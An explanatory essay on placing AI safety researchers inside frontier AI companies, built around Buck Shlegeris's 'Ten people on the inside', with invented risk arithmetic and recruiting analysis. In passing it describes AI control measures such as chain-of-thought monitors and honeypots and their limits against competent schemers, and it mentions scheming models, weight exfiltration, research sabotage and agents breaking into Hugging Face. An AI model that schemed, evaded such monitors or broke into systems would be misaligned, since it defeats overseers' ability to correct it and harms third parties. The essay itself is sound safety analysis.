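# Placing safety researchers inside AI companies: who, with what access, and with what influence

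## The proposal and its background

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Some AI safety researchers argue that people who take catastrophic risk seriously should work inside these companies, including the careless ones, because even a small group could make a careless company much less dangerous. The best-known statement of this view is *Ten people on the inside*, a blog post published on 28 January 2025 by Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, which develops safety techniques for AI companies to use.

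Engineers at a frontier AI company first train a very large neural network to predict text and other data, which takes an enormous amount of computing power (compute). They then train it further to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse some requests. Other staff test the model, and the company sells access through chat products and programming interfaces. Employees also use the model, often before the public can, to write code and run experiments. This internal deployment matters for safety because a model that helps with the company's research works close to the systems that hold it and its successors.

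An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Most misalignment is a nuisance, but it becomes a catastrophic risk when the system is capable enough to pursue those aims despite human resistance, for instance by copying itself out of the company's control or sabotaging the research meant to correct it. Many researchers worry especially about scheming, in which a model behaves well when it expects to be watched and pursues other aims when it expects not to be caught.

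People who work on the problem disagree about how likely this is. The interviewer Robert Wiblin writes that most AI safety researchers expect AI systems to end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's unless someone makes a massive effort to prevent it. His guest Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind, sees no particularly compelling argument that this happens by default. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the economically valuable work people do.) Doubts go further outside the safety field, where Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, names Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the research leaders who considered the talk of a threat to humanity overhyped and AGI decades away. The proposal to place people inside companies does not depend on the most pessimistic estimates. Shah, for example,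 leads a team that works on this danger even though he does not regard it as the default outcome.

### What the safety researchers work on

Shah's team has published an unusually full account of its work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main team for technical work on existential risk from AI.

Part of the work is meant to give models the right goals in the first place. The team studies how the later stages of training affect the safety of Gemini, Google's main model, and works with the Gemini teams to get improvements into the released version. It also studies amplified oversight, which means ways for a weak overseer, such as a person, to give good feedback to a much stronger AI system. Most of the oversight work is on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that one may expose a flaw the other has hidden.

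Other work allows for the possibility that all this fails. AI control is the study of measures that prevent serious harm even from a misaligned model, and the most familiar of these is monitoring. Current models write out intermediate reasoning, called their chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a second AI system can check that text for signs of sabotage. Shah and Farquhar acknowledge that the text often misrepresents what the model is doing, but say this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model could have reached the answer without it. On hard tasks the model needs the written reasoning, so a monitor should find relevant information in it. The team and Google's security staff have integrated monitors into the AI agents that Google deploys internally.

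Interpretability researchers look at a model's internal computations instead of its words, and the team has used such methods to help build defences against misuse of Gemini. The team also sets honeypots, realistic situations that give a model an opportunity to commit sabotage. Shah and Farquhar guess that honeypots would miss a very competent schemer but might still catch an early, clumsier one. The team also contributes to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on which security and deployment measures should accompany which dangerous capabilities.

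Shah and Farquhar say their focus has moved towards "landing things in production", which means getting a technique to run in the systems the company uses. Outside researchers can invent a monitor, but somebody with access to the company's code has to install it. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, also list what a researcher gains by being inside: frontier models, information about how the company produced them, and substantial compute. That post is a recruiting notice, so it is probably somewhat too enthusiastic, but the list is uncontroversial.

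Companies use "safety" to cover much more than this. Many of their safety staff block jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), filter harmful content or protect users' wellbeing. The boundary is blurry because, as Goldman notes, some of the most effective methods for controlling today's language models came from researchers whose main concern was future AGI. Any count of safety staff depends heavily on where the boundary is drawn.

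### Insiders and embedded evaluators

A safety researcher can work inside an AI company as an insider or as an embedded evaluator. An insider is an employee who is seriously concerned about catastrophic risk and tries to reduce it. The company pays insiders, assigns their work and can dismiss them, but they may be able to change how it trains and runs its models. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an outside body, assessing the company's models or safety practices. Evaluators have less to fear from an unwelcome finding because the company does not employ them, but they usually have no authority to build or change anything.

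Shlegeris's post is about insiders. Embedded evaluators are a newer group, which Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit in autumn 2026. Ordinary outside testers have less access, as companies' survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) show. The most access OpenAI reported giving them before a release was an API for a version of the model without filters or training to refuse harmful requests, plus the model's chain of thought where an evaluator required it. A confidentiality agreement covers findings from that period, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish them. Testers with this access can learn a lot about a model but little about how the company trains it, monitors it or uses it internally.

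### Four levels of commitment

How much a few insiders can do depends on how seriously their company takes the risk. Shlegeris distinguishes four levels of resources and willingness to deal with misalignment, which he calls regimes.

The most careful regime requires a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If every developer followed this approach, the overall risk from AI would be minimal. Shlegeris puts numbers on it. The developer wants the chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment to be below 1% overall, and below 5% if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures. The 5% limit assumes a hostile model, so it depends only on the strength of the safeguards, while the 1% limit also accounts for the chance that the model isn't hostile. Suppose that only a model that tries hard ever escapes, and that the safeguards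 would fail against it exactly 5% of the time. The developer then meets the 1% limit only if the chance of having such a model is below one in five, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Shlegeris thinks some developers hope for lower risk than this.

A rushed reasonable developer takes the problem seriously but is in a huge hurry, so it is much less able to implement measures carefully or err on the side of caution. A rushed unreasonable developer is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.

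In the existential war regime, the developer is at war, perhaps with a hostile nation or with other AIs, and considers defeat at least as bad as an AI takeover. It then makes sense to use a dangerous model whenever doing so lowers the chance of defeat by more than it raises the chance of takeover. Shlegeris says only that a developer in this position should be much more aggressive.

He complains that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead over its rivals. He doubts that companies under competitive pressure will hold themselves to the safety-case standard. If very capable AI arrives soon, he thinks it pretty likely that at least some of the leading companies will show no more political will than his rushed unreasonable developer. He also thinks that people could substantially improve matters in such a company, so he considers the scenario worth planning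 for. He is asking for a marginal shift of effort toward it, while planning for careful developers continues.

A commenter under the post pointed out a gap in this reasoning during a related exchange about how soon AGI will come. Plans differ enormously in how useful they would be if they worked, so the best use of a researcher's time may well be a plan that pays off only in a minority of possible futures. How much effort to spend on bad companies therefore depends on what that effort would achieve there, as well as on how likely such companies are.

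The forecast has held up reasonably well. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some cited what competitors might do, which is the pressure Shlegeris had in mind. The finding is much weaker evidence that any of the four is an *unreasonable* developer, since a company can drop a promise to pause and still put real work into safeguards.

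### Ten people in a careless company

Shlegeris then describes one version of the rushed unreasonable developer, in which ten people inside the company are really concerned about catastrophic risk from misalignment. The company as a whole pays occasional lip service to the dangers of AGI, but it does not take misalignment very seriously, and perhaps takes scheming least seriously of all.

The ten can act because the company, like many startups, is a do-ocracy, a workplace where whoever does a piece of work largely decides how to do it. Nobody has asked for their safety measures, but nobody stops them either. They have little political capital, meaning the goodwill and standing that a group can use to get an unwelcome decision accepted. The company tolerates them for as long as that is easier than firing them.

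It follows that their measures have to be cheap in compute and must put very little extra work on anyone else. If a measure makes a colleague's job harder, Shlegeris expects the company to undo it. Within their own team the ten can build things as complicated as they like. He sees three jobs for them, the same three that a responsible developer would have:

- gathering concrete evidence of risk, to increase the company's willingness to act;
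- installing safeguards that make an escape or another serious problem less likely;
- doing alignment research, with the aim of producing a model that people can be as comfortable as possible deferring to.

Shlegeris imagines this in two settings. In one, a single company leads the field and is this irresponsible, so it poses most of the danger. In the other, several companies deploy powerful AI at about the same time and some of them are careless. In that case, he thinks the ten should concentrate on keeping their own company from causing a catastrophe and leave research for the common good to people at better companies. He calls it "scarily plausible" that something like this will happen, and thinks the ten could substantially reduce the risk from their company if they were really thoughtful about it.

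The scenario is a planning exercise and names no company. According to one reply under the post, Anthropic is different because many people there would try to implement reasonable safety techniques anyway. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found something like lip service at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where they judged that the leadership's reassuring public statements diverge from the company's commercial conduct and its stance on legislation. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, though this may partly be because xAI had not returned the institute's survey.

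### How many safety staff there are

Safety researchers have worked in these companies for about as long as the companies have existed. OpenAI has employed people on AGI safety since its founding in 2015, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that would put more weight on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety there and only about 16 were left by that August, some months after OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team. These figures are his own estimate, and he decided who counted. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that departures continued into October 2026, when the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports resigned and the company fired three safety researchers.

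The two usable estimates of the teams' current size measure different things. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people who work full-time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability. It estimates that Anthropic has 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, out of about 600 worldwide. The author made what he calls an intuitive guess after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Commenters thought the company figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40, and another inferred from the author's past upward revisions that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. The author accepted that he could be underestimating and that the count excludes staff who work on safety only some of the time.

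The broader estimate, from March 2026, appeared in Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). After the companies declined to give her staff figures, Olson turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic. The count covers security and users' mental health as well as alignment, and includes temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none gave its own number. Anthropic said the figure for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. A few months later, when the Future of Life Institute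 asked companies for the size of their technical safety teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts.

Neither estimate gives safety researchers as a share of research staff. The 373 come to about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people whom the four companies employ, but that total includes sales, legal and office staff. In the discussion under Shlegeris's post, one participant assumed a company with around 1,000 researchers, which would make the ten insiders 1% of them. Against the same round number, the narrow 2025 counts would put OpenAI at 1.5% and Anthropic at 4%. These are guesses divided by a guess, and good for the order of magnitude only. Still, on the narrow definition ten is not a fanciful number: it falls between the estimates for Meta and OpenAI. (The counts are of people whose job is safety research, who need not all share Shlegeris's worries, while some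 people who do share them work elsewhere in the company.)

Another way to measure the share is by what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) finds that safety's share of publications is rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. The author warns that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while the people who build its products publicize their work more.

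Any of these shares can go out of date within months. According to Fortune (2026), research and engineering staff have grown by roughly 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. Technical safety research worldwide has grown by 21% a year, according to the 2025 field analysis. If Anthropic's safety teams grew at only 21% while the rest of its technical staff grew at 152%, the safety teams' share would fall by about half in a year.

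## Why a few people might matter

Shlegeris did not write his argument out as premises, but it rests on three claims and a conclusion about whose work is worth most:

1. Some of the leading AI companies will be careless about misalignment.
2. Cheap measures exist that would reduce the risk from a careless company.
3. Nobody will apply those measures unless someone inside the company cares about the risk.
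4. Therefore the first few such people are worth far more than later ones.

The three claims only show that a few people are better than none. The conclusion also depends on diminishing returns. A small group must be able to put most of the easy measures in place alone, leaving mainly harder or marginal ones for people who arrive later. Shlegeris makes both points in *Ten people on the inside*. He writes that ten is much better than zero, and that every major developer should have at least some staff working hard on misalignment with a minimal budget. In the comments, he treats extra people at a well-staffed company as worth much less.

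### Whether leading companies will be careless

This forecast is about companies with far more capable AI than today's, so their present conduct is only a rough guide, though not an encouraging one. When reviewers for the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on existential safety in July 2026, the best grade was a D+ and six companies got an F. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral also failed overall. Of these three, xAI competes most directly with the leaders. The reviewers found that its tests for dangerous capabilities had no data on AI research and development, and that it had no procedure connecting a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release.

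An obvious weakness of the grades is that a company that did good work in private would get a poor one. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, and xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey.

In xAI's case, though, reporting from inside the company agrees with the grade. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin), a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, reported that the AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people. The figure for xAI comes from two unnamed people, and the company did not respond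 to the newspaper's questions. Most of the article is about sexualised images, which are a different problem from misalignment, but a company with three people working on all major harms can't have had many working on scheming.

In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that too many AI developers don't believe in the risks, or perhaps don't care, and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down. This is a convenient belief for someone in his position (his wife is Anthropic's president and one of its founders), but it fits the other evidence.

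It is less clear that a careless company will be in the lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the institute's best overall grades and also make many of the most capable models. But a company can outscore weak competitors and still fall well short of what Shlegeris would call reasonable.

### Whether cheap measures would work

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company can get very large safety benefits for a very small "safety tax", meaning the competitiveness it gives up for safety. One of his examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make the company's models much harder to jailbreak. Monitoring how the company's own staff and AI agents use its models is a more relevant example for a group worried about misalignment. Critics commenting on Shlegeris's post dispute how many useful measures are easy to adopt if you count the burden on colleagues, though one of them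 conceded that monitoring after the fact was probably feasible.

A low-effort measure also has to reduce the risk, and there is no direct evidence on how much it would, because nobody has observed and compared AI catastrophes at companies with and without such measures. The effect depends on how hard the problem turns out to be. If advanced models are well behaved by default, low-effort safeguards add little. If a model is much more capable than the people and systems overseeing it, and persistently tries to escape, a simple monitor will probably not stop it.

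Relatively simple measures matter most between those extremes. Karnofsky describes a period in which AI systems are roughly as capable as people, and perhaps somewhat misaligned, but do not all seek power. Such measures might then be enough to get useful work out of these systems. He thinks even a few months of this could produce millions of person-years of research, some of which would go into making later systems safe.

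Karnofsky also describes a misaligned AI that most monitoring would miss because it does nothing wrong. It might stay helpful and honest while it waits for people to put it in charge of nearly everything. Researchers might still find signs of deception in the model's internal computations, but he doubts that these would convince many people without any bad behaviour.

### Whether anyone would apply them anyway

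The claim that nobody will act unless an insider cares is the weakest of the three. Companies also do safety work under pressure from customers, regulators or bad publicity.

This objection has become stronger since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay written after the incident, argues that companies now have much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security. Each company will spend roughly what its commercial interests justify. If a charity or a volunteer supplies some of that work, the company can spend less on it, and the total amount of work hardly changes. On this view, an insider who installs a safeguard that the company would have wanted within a few months has mainly saved the company money.

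The same essay, however, gives a reason to want concerned people in the job. Staff who don't care about existential safety may work towards whatever measure of safety is easiest to show. For instance, they might train a model until it stops displaying a worrying behaviour without finding out why the behaviour occurred, which could make the model better at deception. The company can point to a monitor and a good test score whoever does the work, but concerned staff would respond differently when the monitor finds something.

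Legal pressure has had some effect even at xAI, which states that its safety framework complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (xAI, 2025). The company therefore has a written policy on catastrophic risk, whatever its staff believe, but Future of Life Institute reviewers judged the framework's thresholds to be effectively non-binding.

Scandal had an effect too. After Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced a wave of sexualised images of real people, Siddiqui and colleagues found that xAI was trying to recruit more AI safety staff. One of the new jobs was to build systems for detecting abuse, spam and threats to children. This work is useful, but it addresses the kind of harm that had just made the news. Scheming is different because a competent AI schemer would not cause a public scandal until it was too late to respond.

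Outside pressure will probably produce safeguards against failures that customers, journalists or regulators can see, but safeguards against failures that nobody outside has noticed yet probably require someone inside the company to care about them.

### What the ten people would do

Ten people cannot make a large company careful by themselves, but they might persuade others to help by gathering evidence of risk, the first of the three jobs that Shlegeris gives them. Suppose they catch one of the company's own models sabotaging an experiment. A manager who has dismissed scheming as speculation can now read the logs, and may agree to a precaution that he would have refused a month earlier. One commenter under *Ten people on the inside* warned that a very irresponsible company might forbid publication or stop the research because the results threaten its interests. The commenter added that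 such a company might also distrust evidence from elsewhere, and did not know how to weigh the two worries. If both are right, the most useful evidence is about the company's own models, and colleagues are the main audience for it.

Shlegeris has thought most about safety measures, the focus of his research. The ten can make an escape less likely without fixing a model's goals. For example, they can set up a monitor that checks what internal AI agents are doing and alerts a person when one tries to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). The monitor is useful even if the team doesn't know why the agent tried this, and the team can build most of it without asking the people who train the model to change anything.

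Alignment research, the search for a model that people can comfortably defer to, is the most ambitious of the jobs. At some point AI systems may do research, including safety research, much faster than people can check it, and a careless company will probably let them. The outcome then depends on whether those systems are trustworthy. Ten people could study this question on their own, but to change the released model they would have to influence how the company trains it, and many other employees have a stake in that.

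Another commenter suggested that if safety measures and alignment research prove too ambitious in such a bad situation, the ten could put some effort into fail-safes. These might prevent the worst outcomes, even though they would not lead to a good one. The commenter was unsure whether this was realistic.

### One careless leader or several careless equals

How the ten should divide their time depends on whether their company has a clear lead. If it does, most of the danger comes from its models, and a rival with weaker models gains less by perfecting its own safeguards. Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies that have fallen behind should perhaps prioritize exportable research, which is safety work that another company, in this case the leader, can easily adopt.

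A responsible company would find it hard to give its safety research to a competitor that was ahead. It would have to recognise that it was behind, and one commenter pointed out that companies keep important information about their capabilities private, so none of them can easily tell how far ahead another is. It would also be using its best safety work to protect the world from a competitor while its own models got less attention. The commenter had trouble imagining a company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible. Giving research away is a smaller concession than yielding, but it would probably meet some of the same resistance.

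When several companies have equally good models, by contrast, Shlegeris wants insiders at a careless company to work on that company's own safety and leave research that benefits everyone to others. People at the other companies have more freedom to do that research, but they cannot install a monitor in the careless company's systems.

In both situations, people outside the company can help the ten achieve much more. Shlegeris expects far more people who worry about existential risk to be outside the careless company, at other AI companies or independent organisations, than inside it. These outsiders can invent a technique, test it on models they have access to, find out how it fails and publish working code. The insiders then only have to adapt it to their company's systems.

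As a made-up example, suppose a monitoring technique takes five person-years to develop and three person-months to install. Ten people who do both will finish about two techniques in a year. If outsiders do all the development, the same ten people can install forty. The real gain would be smaller, since outsiders don't know the company's systems and will get some details wrong. The gain also depends on outsiders choosing techniques that a small team has the resources to run, which is why Shlegeris wants research on low-budget measures to begin before anyone needs them. He calls this an important part of the motivation for Redwood's work on AI control.

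Karnofsky describes the same strategy from inside a company that considers itself responsible. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic can reduce risk by developing safety measures that place little burden on a competitive company, then getting other companies to adopt them. In his version, the other companies adopt a measure because the burden is small or because they want to look responsible to recruits. If this works, it can spread safeguards to companies with no insiders, but probably only safeguards that take little skill or interest to adopt. Other safeguards require an insider at the receiving company.

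### An invented example with three companies

Suppose three companies train equally powerful AI. Each has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the three risks are independent. The probability that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the total risk is 27.1%.

If ten concerned people join one of the companies and cut its risk from 10% to 8%, the total risk falls to 1 − (0.92 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 25.5%. That two-point cut at one company lowers the total by only about 1.6 points, because there is a 19% chance that at least one of the other two companies causes a catastrophe anyway. With ten people at each company, the total falls to 1 − 0.92³, or 22.1%.

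The two-point cut is the most doubtful number here, and no data supports it. If the ten achieve nothing, the total stays at 27.1%. If they have a one-in-four chance of achieving the full cut at one company and otherwise achieve nothing, the expected total is 26.7%. They could also do harm, as critics of joining argue. If their presence raised their company's risk from 10% to 11%, the total would rise to 27.9%.

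The risks may not be independent either. The companies use similar methods, so a flaw in a shared training method could produce a scheming model at all of them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a single shared cause has a 10% chance of occurring and leads to a catastrophe at every company that does not stop it. The total risk is then only 10%. Ten people who stop it at one company a fifth of the time do not lower that total, because the catastrophe still happens at the other two.

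Ten people at each company would help, but how much depends on whether their safeguards succeed together. If all three groups use a measure that either works everywhere or fails everywhere, the total falls to 8%. If each group independently has a 20% chance of success, all three succeed only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and the total hardly changes.

| Where groups of ten work | Independent risks | One shared cause |
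|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 27.1% | 10% |
| One company | 25.5% | 10% |
| All three companies | 22.1% | 8% to 9.9% |

The real situation is probably between the two columns, since the companies train their models in similar ways but differ in security, staff and internal rules. A shared cause weakens the case for placing one isolated group but strengthens the case for research that other companies can use, because one technique that works can then protect every company that adopts it.

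The example also assumes that a catastrophe at one company is a catastrophe for everyone. Karnofsky, who is more hopeful, thinks that several responsible companies could use their own AI systems to detect and counter a rogue system, and that the side with 90% of the resources has usually won in the past. If he is right, the total risk is lower than the multiplication gives, and safeguards at two companies provide some protection against an accident at the third.

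If the leading company is careless and poses all of the danger, and ten people reduce its risk from 10% to 8%, the world's risk falls by the full two percentage points.

### Diminishing returns and the exception for Anthropic

In the example, spreading thirty people across three companies reduces the total risk more than placing them all at one. Suppose that at any one of the three companies, the first ten people cut the risk from 10% to 8%, the next ten cut it to 7.5%, and the last ten cut it to 7.2%. If the risks are independent, the total risk is 24.8% when all thirty join one company and 22.1% when ten join each. These numbers are again invented, but spreading people out is better whenever each extra group at the same company achieves much less than the one before.

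Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He was replying to a question under *Ten people on the inside* about whether its argument implies that fewer safety researchers should leave leading companies in protest. He made an exception for Anthropic, because so many people there would already try to apply reasonable techniques that one more adds much less. He added that working there might still make sense, especially for someone who considers it a good place to do exportable research.

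Ten more people would enlarge Anthropic's group of 40 by a quarter and triple Meta's group of 5, based on rough staff counts from 2025.

Some people who have joined Anthropic accept this point. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a large philanthropic funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He called it a real concern that Anthropic already takes up too much of the field's talent, some of which might be more useful elsewhere. He went anyway because he thought the job suited him better than any comparable job at another company, and that having many colleagues with the same focus also had benefits. This is consistent with Shlegeris's view, which is about the average extra recruit. Someone with a rare skill may still be more useful at a company that needs it.

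Adding more people inside a company has diminishing returns for raising the alarm, as well as for building safeguards. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to join a frontier AI company, is sympathetic to having someone in a position to warn the world of an imminent AI takeover. But it argues that companies will reserve the most important information for senior researchers, and that some people already inside say privately that they would speak out. A newcomer is unlikely to see more than they do. This argument is much weaker at a company where nobody is ready to speak out.

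Each additional safety researcher may also add more than the last, up to a point. One person can't run a monitor around the clock, investigate its alerts and argue for more resources in the same week. At xAI, two or three people on the safety team were evidently not enough to make the company careful. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer there, is suing the company. He alleges that he complained repeatedly about its neglect of safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leadership. If his claims are accurate, xAI had at least one employee who cared about safety but could not get its leaders to listen. The most valuable recruit at such a company may then be a later one, who turns a few isolated people into a working team.

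## Choosing the people

Shlegeris says little about who his ten people are, beyond their concern about misalignment. In the comments under *Ten people on the inside*, Shah said that ten AGI safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. He granted that a really well-selected ten might be able to do something, but saw no reason to assume such a group in this scenario. In a reply, someone who is apparently Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", and added that this is atypical, though not totally absent, among people who work on AI safety.

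Both sides therefore expect a random group to struggle, but they disagree about whether a careless company is likely to get a better one. Shah guesses at about 0.3% of the company's total computing power for ten random researchers and perhaps 1% for ten well-selected ones, which gives a rough idea of how much he thinks selection matters.

### The odds with and without selection

Suppose that one safety researcher in five has the necessary political skill, a share invented for illustration. If ten researchers drawn independently from the field join a company, on average two of them will have the skill. The chance that none has it is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, and the chance that three or more have it is 32.2%.

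Now suppose somebody screens the candidates first, perhaps by talking to people who have worked with them. The screen is mediocre, passing 80% of those who have the skill and 30% of those who lack it. Out of 100 candidates, 16 of the 20 skilled ones pass, and so do 24 of the 80 others. Skilled people make up 40% of those who pass, and a group of ten from this pool has three or more skilled people 83.3% of the time.

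Selection can also lower the share of skilled people. If the people hired tend to dislike office politics, that share might be only one in ten.

| Share of recruits with the skill | None of the ten has it | Three or more have it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (selection against it) | 34.9% | 7.0% |
| 20% (random) | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| 40% (mediocre screen) | 0.6% | 83.3% |

The threshold of three is arbitrary, chosen because a group with three such people can lose one and still have two to share the arguing. The draws also may not be independent. People who come through the same fellowship or hiring manager tend to resemble one another, so a group with no politically skilled members, or with many, is more likely than the table shows.

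Screening requires many candidates for a field this small. To fill ten places, one company needs 25 candidates if it hires everyone who passes, but 125 if it hires only one in five of those who pass. Those 125 would be about a fifth of the roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers in the 2025 field analysis. Finding three people already known for this skill and choosing the other seven for something else would take much less screening.

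### What the group needs

Ten people can divide some qualities among themselves, while others are necessary in nearly everyone.

Nearly everyone needs enough technical skill for colleagues to trust them to change a working system. One commenter on Shlegeris's post said that people in a company usually move on once something barely works, and that anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. An engineer with a record of careful changes will get permission more easily than a stranger with a good argument. Farquhar and Shah expect even researchers on their team to be fairly skilled engineers. They mostly care how productive a candidate is with strong coding agents (AI systems that write and run software), and they expect most candidates who choose not to use agents in engineering interviews to fail.

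The group must also be able to get safeguards running in the company's own systems. Shah told Wiblin in their 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in December 2025, that his team had a lot of ideas but found implementing them harder, and that it increasingly needed people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it". Implementation is hard partly because Gemini is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed and fluency in many languages. A change that improves safety can damage something unrelated, so somebody has to check for this before the change goes in. The work therefore involves more software engineering than it did a year or two earlier. Shah still looks for conceptual ability and research taste, because whoever installs a safeguard also has to design a good test of whether it works.

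Some researchers who can do this work may not want to do it for years. Shah advises researchers who want companies to use their methods to try the simplest solution first and try hard to make it work. Academic publishing tends to reward complicated solutions, so a person who takes this advice may have few papers to show for it. Google (2026) advertised for someone to train safety into Gemini who would "own the path from research to production" and measure whether the training makes models safer in deployment. That job would not suit anyone who loses interest once an experiment has worked.

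A few members need political judgement, which at this level mostly means knowing what to ask for. Shah thinks outsiders should model an AI company as apathetic rather than hostile. It will do a few things for safety at a time, so an advocate has to choose those few well, spell out what each involves, and show that it won't hurt anything else the company cares about. He was talking about a company whose leaders he believes do care about safety. At a careless company, a bad choice would do the group more harm because it has so little goodwill to begin with.

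Tolerance of an unpleasant workplace probably matters just as much. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left leading AI companies they considered insufficiently cautious. He says most left because they found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. One commenter thought they had left because staying wasn't viable for the work they wanted to do. Another replied that this didn't seem true for someone willing to put up with the environment and focus on implementing safeguards or preparing to implement them. If a group of ten loses 30% of its members each year and cannot replace them, it has three or four left after three years, compared with about seven if it loses 10% a year.

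Some of the unpleasantness comes from outside. In a discussion of how people argue about AI safety, Shah wrote that he constantly experiences people "knifing me", including by pushing strategies that would add almost no safety and destroy his ability to get anything done. He told 80,000 Hours that his mood doesn't change much from day to day and that he concentrates on what he can control. A steady mood is hard to teach, so it is worth looking for in a recruit.

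At least one member should be senior, or have a senior ally. Shah's team has an advisory role, and when he thinks something is wrong he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan. Dragan used to head safety and now co-leads Gemini's post-training, the later stages of training that shape how the model behaves. If she agrees with him, she can take a recommendation against launching the model one step higher. In a large company, a junior engineer's warning has to get past more managers, any of whom can drop it, and a team of ten graduates would have this problem however talented they were and however well they did everything else.

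### Where these qualities conflict

A careless company will find it easiest to keep someone who causes no trouble, but that person may not object when it matters. A commenter on *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. Someone can believe that a company's plans are extremely dangerous and still work through small, polite requests. Such a person would be the ideal insider for Shlegeris's scenario.

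Until something serious happens, an alarmed person with good manners behaves like a person who goes along with everything. A candidate's opinions about AI risk are therefore weak evidence. A record of bringing a manager unwelcome news, sticking to it under pressure and staying on working terms afterwards is more useful.

Using moderate methods may also gradually weaken an insider's own beliefs. Another participant in the same discussion complained that people who share a comfortable consensus treat others as extremists when the evidence leads them to disagree. An insider who spends years avoiding that label has a strong incentive to find the consensus convincing.

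Shah would object to some of this. When 80,000 Hours asked whether his team could veto a model, he said the question assumes the team and the company are adversaries, which he considers an unhealthy way to work. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. This is sensible when decision makers want the information, but the ten people Shlegeris describes work for managers who mostly don't, and some of them will have to keep pressing a point after those managers stop listening.

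It is also hard to find people who are both senior and worried about the risks. An employee usually becomes senior by spending years on what the company values, which at a careless company means making models more capable or selling them. The most worried people are the least likely to have accepted that work. Those who did may have the standing to stop a launch, but they may also have more reasons to let it go ahead.

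Implementation work also conflicts, though more mildly, with building a reputation. Published research earns respect from colleagues and job offers from other employers, but an insider who spends three years installing monitors produces little of it. A group can get around this by including one or two people whose reputations are already secure.

### Who does the selecting

Nobody outside a company can fill its jobs, because the company decides which applicants to hire and the applicants decide which offers to accept.

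At Google DeepMind, people who worry about existential risk hire for the safety team. Farquhar and Shah look for candidates who agree with the team's mission, meaning they believe AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. They also want agency and teamwork. They use "agency" to mean taking initiative and coping well with uncertainty, which is close to the "hustle" in the reply to Shah.

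Political savvy is not on their list. They say the team prefers knowledge to advocacy, so it mainly develops techniques and produces evidence to settle factual disagreements. In reply to a comment, Shah explained that this preference matters most for internal decisions, such as how much time the team should spend networking or building influence to get safeguards into products. He wrote that the team "tends to seek wizard power rather than king power", roughly the power to make things as opposed to directing people.

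This is a reasonable choice for his team, which reports significant support from the company's leadership. But as a result, one of the best-known safety teams does not teach the political skill that Shlegeris's scenario requires. If other careful companies hire the same way, recruiters will find fewer insiders with that skill among experienced safety staff than the size of those teams suggests.

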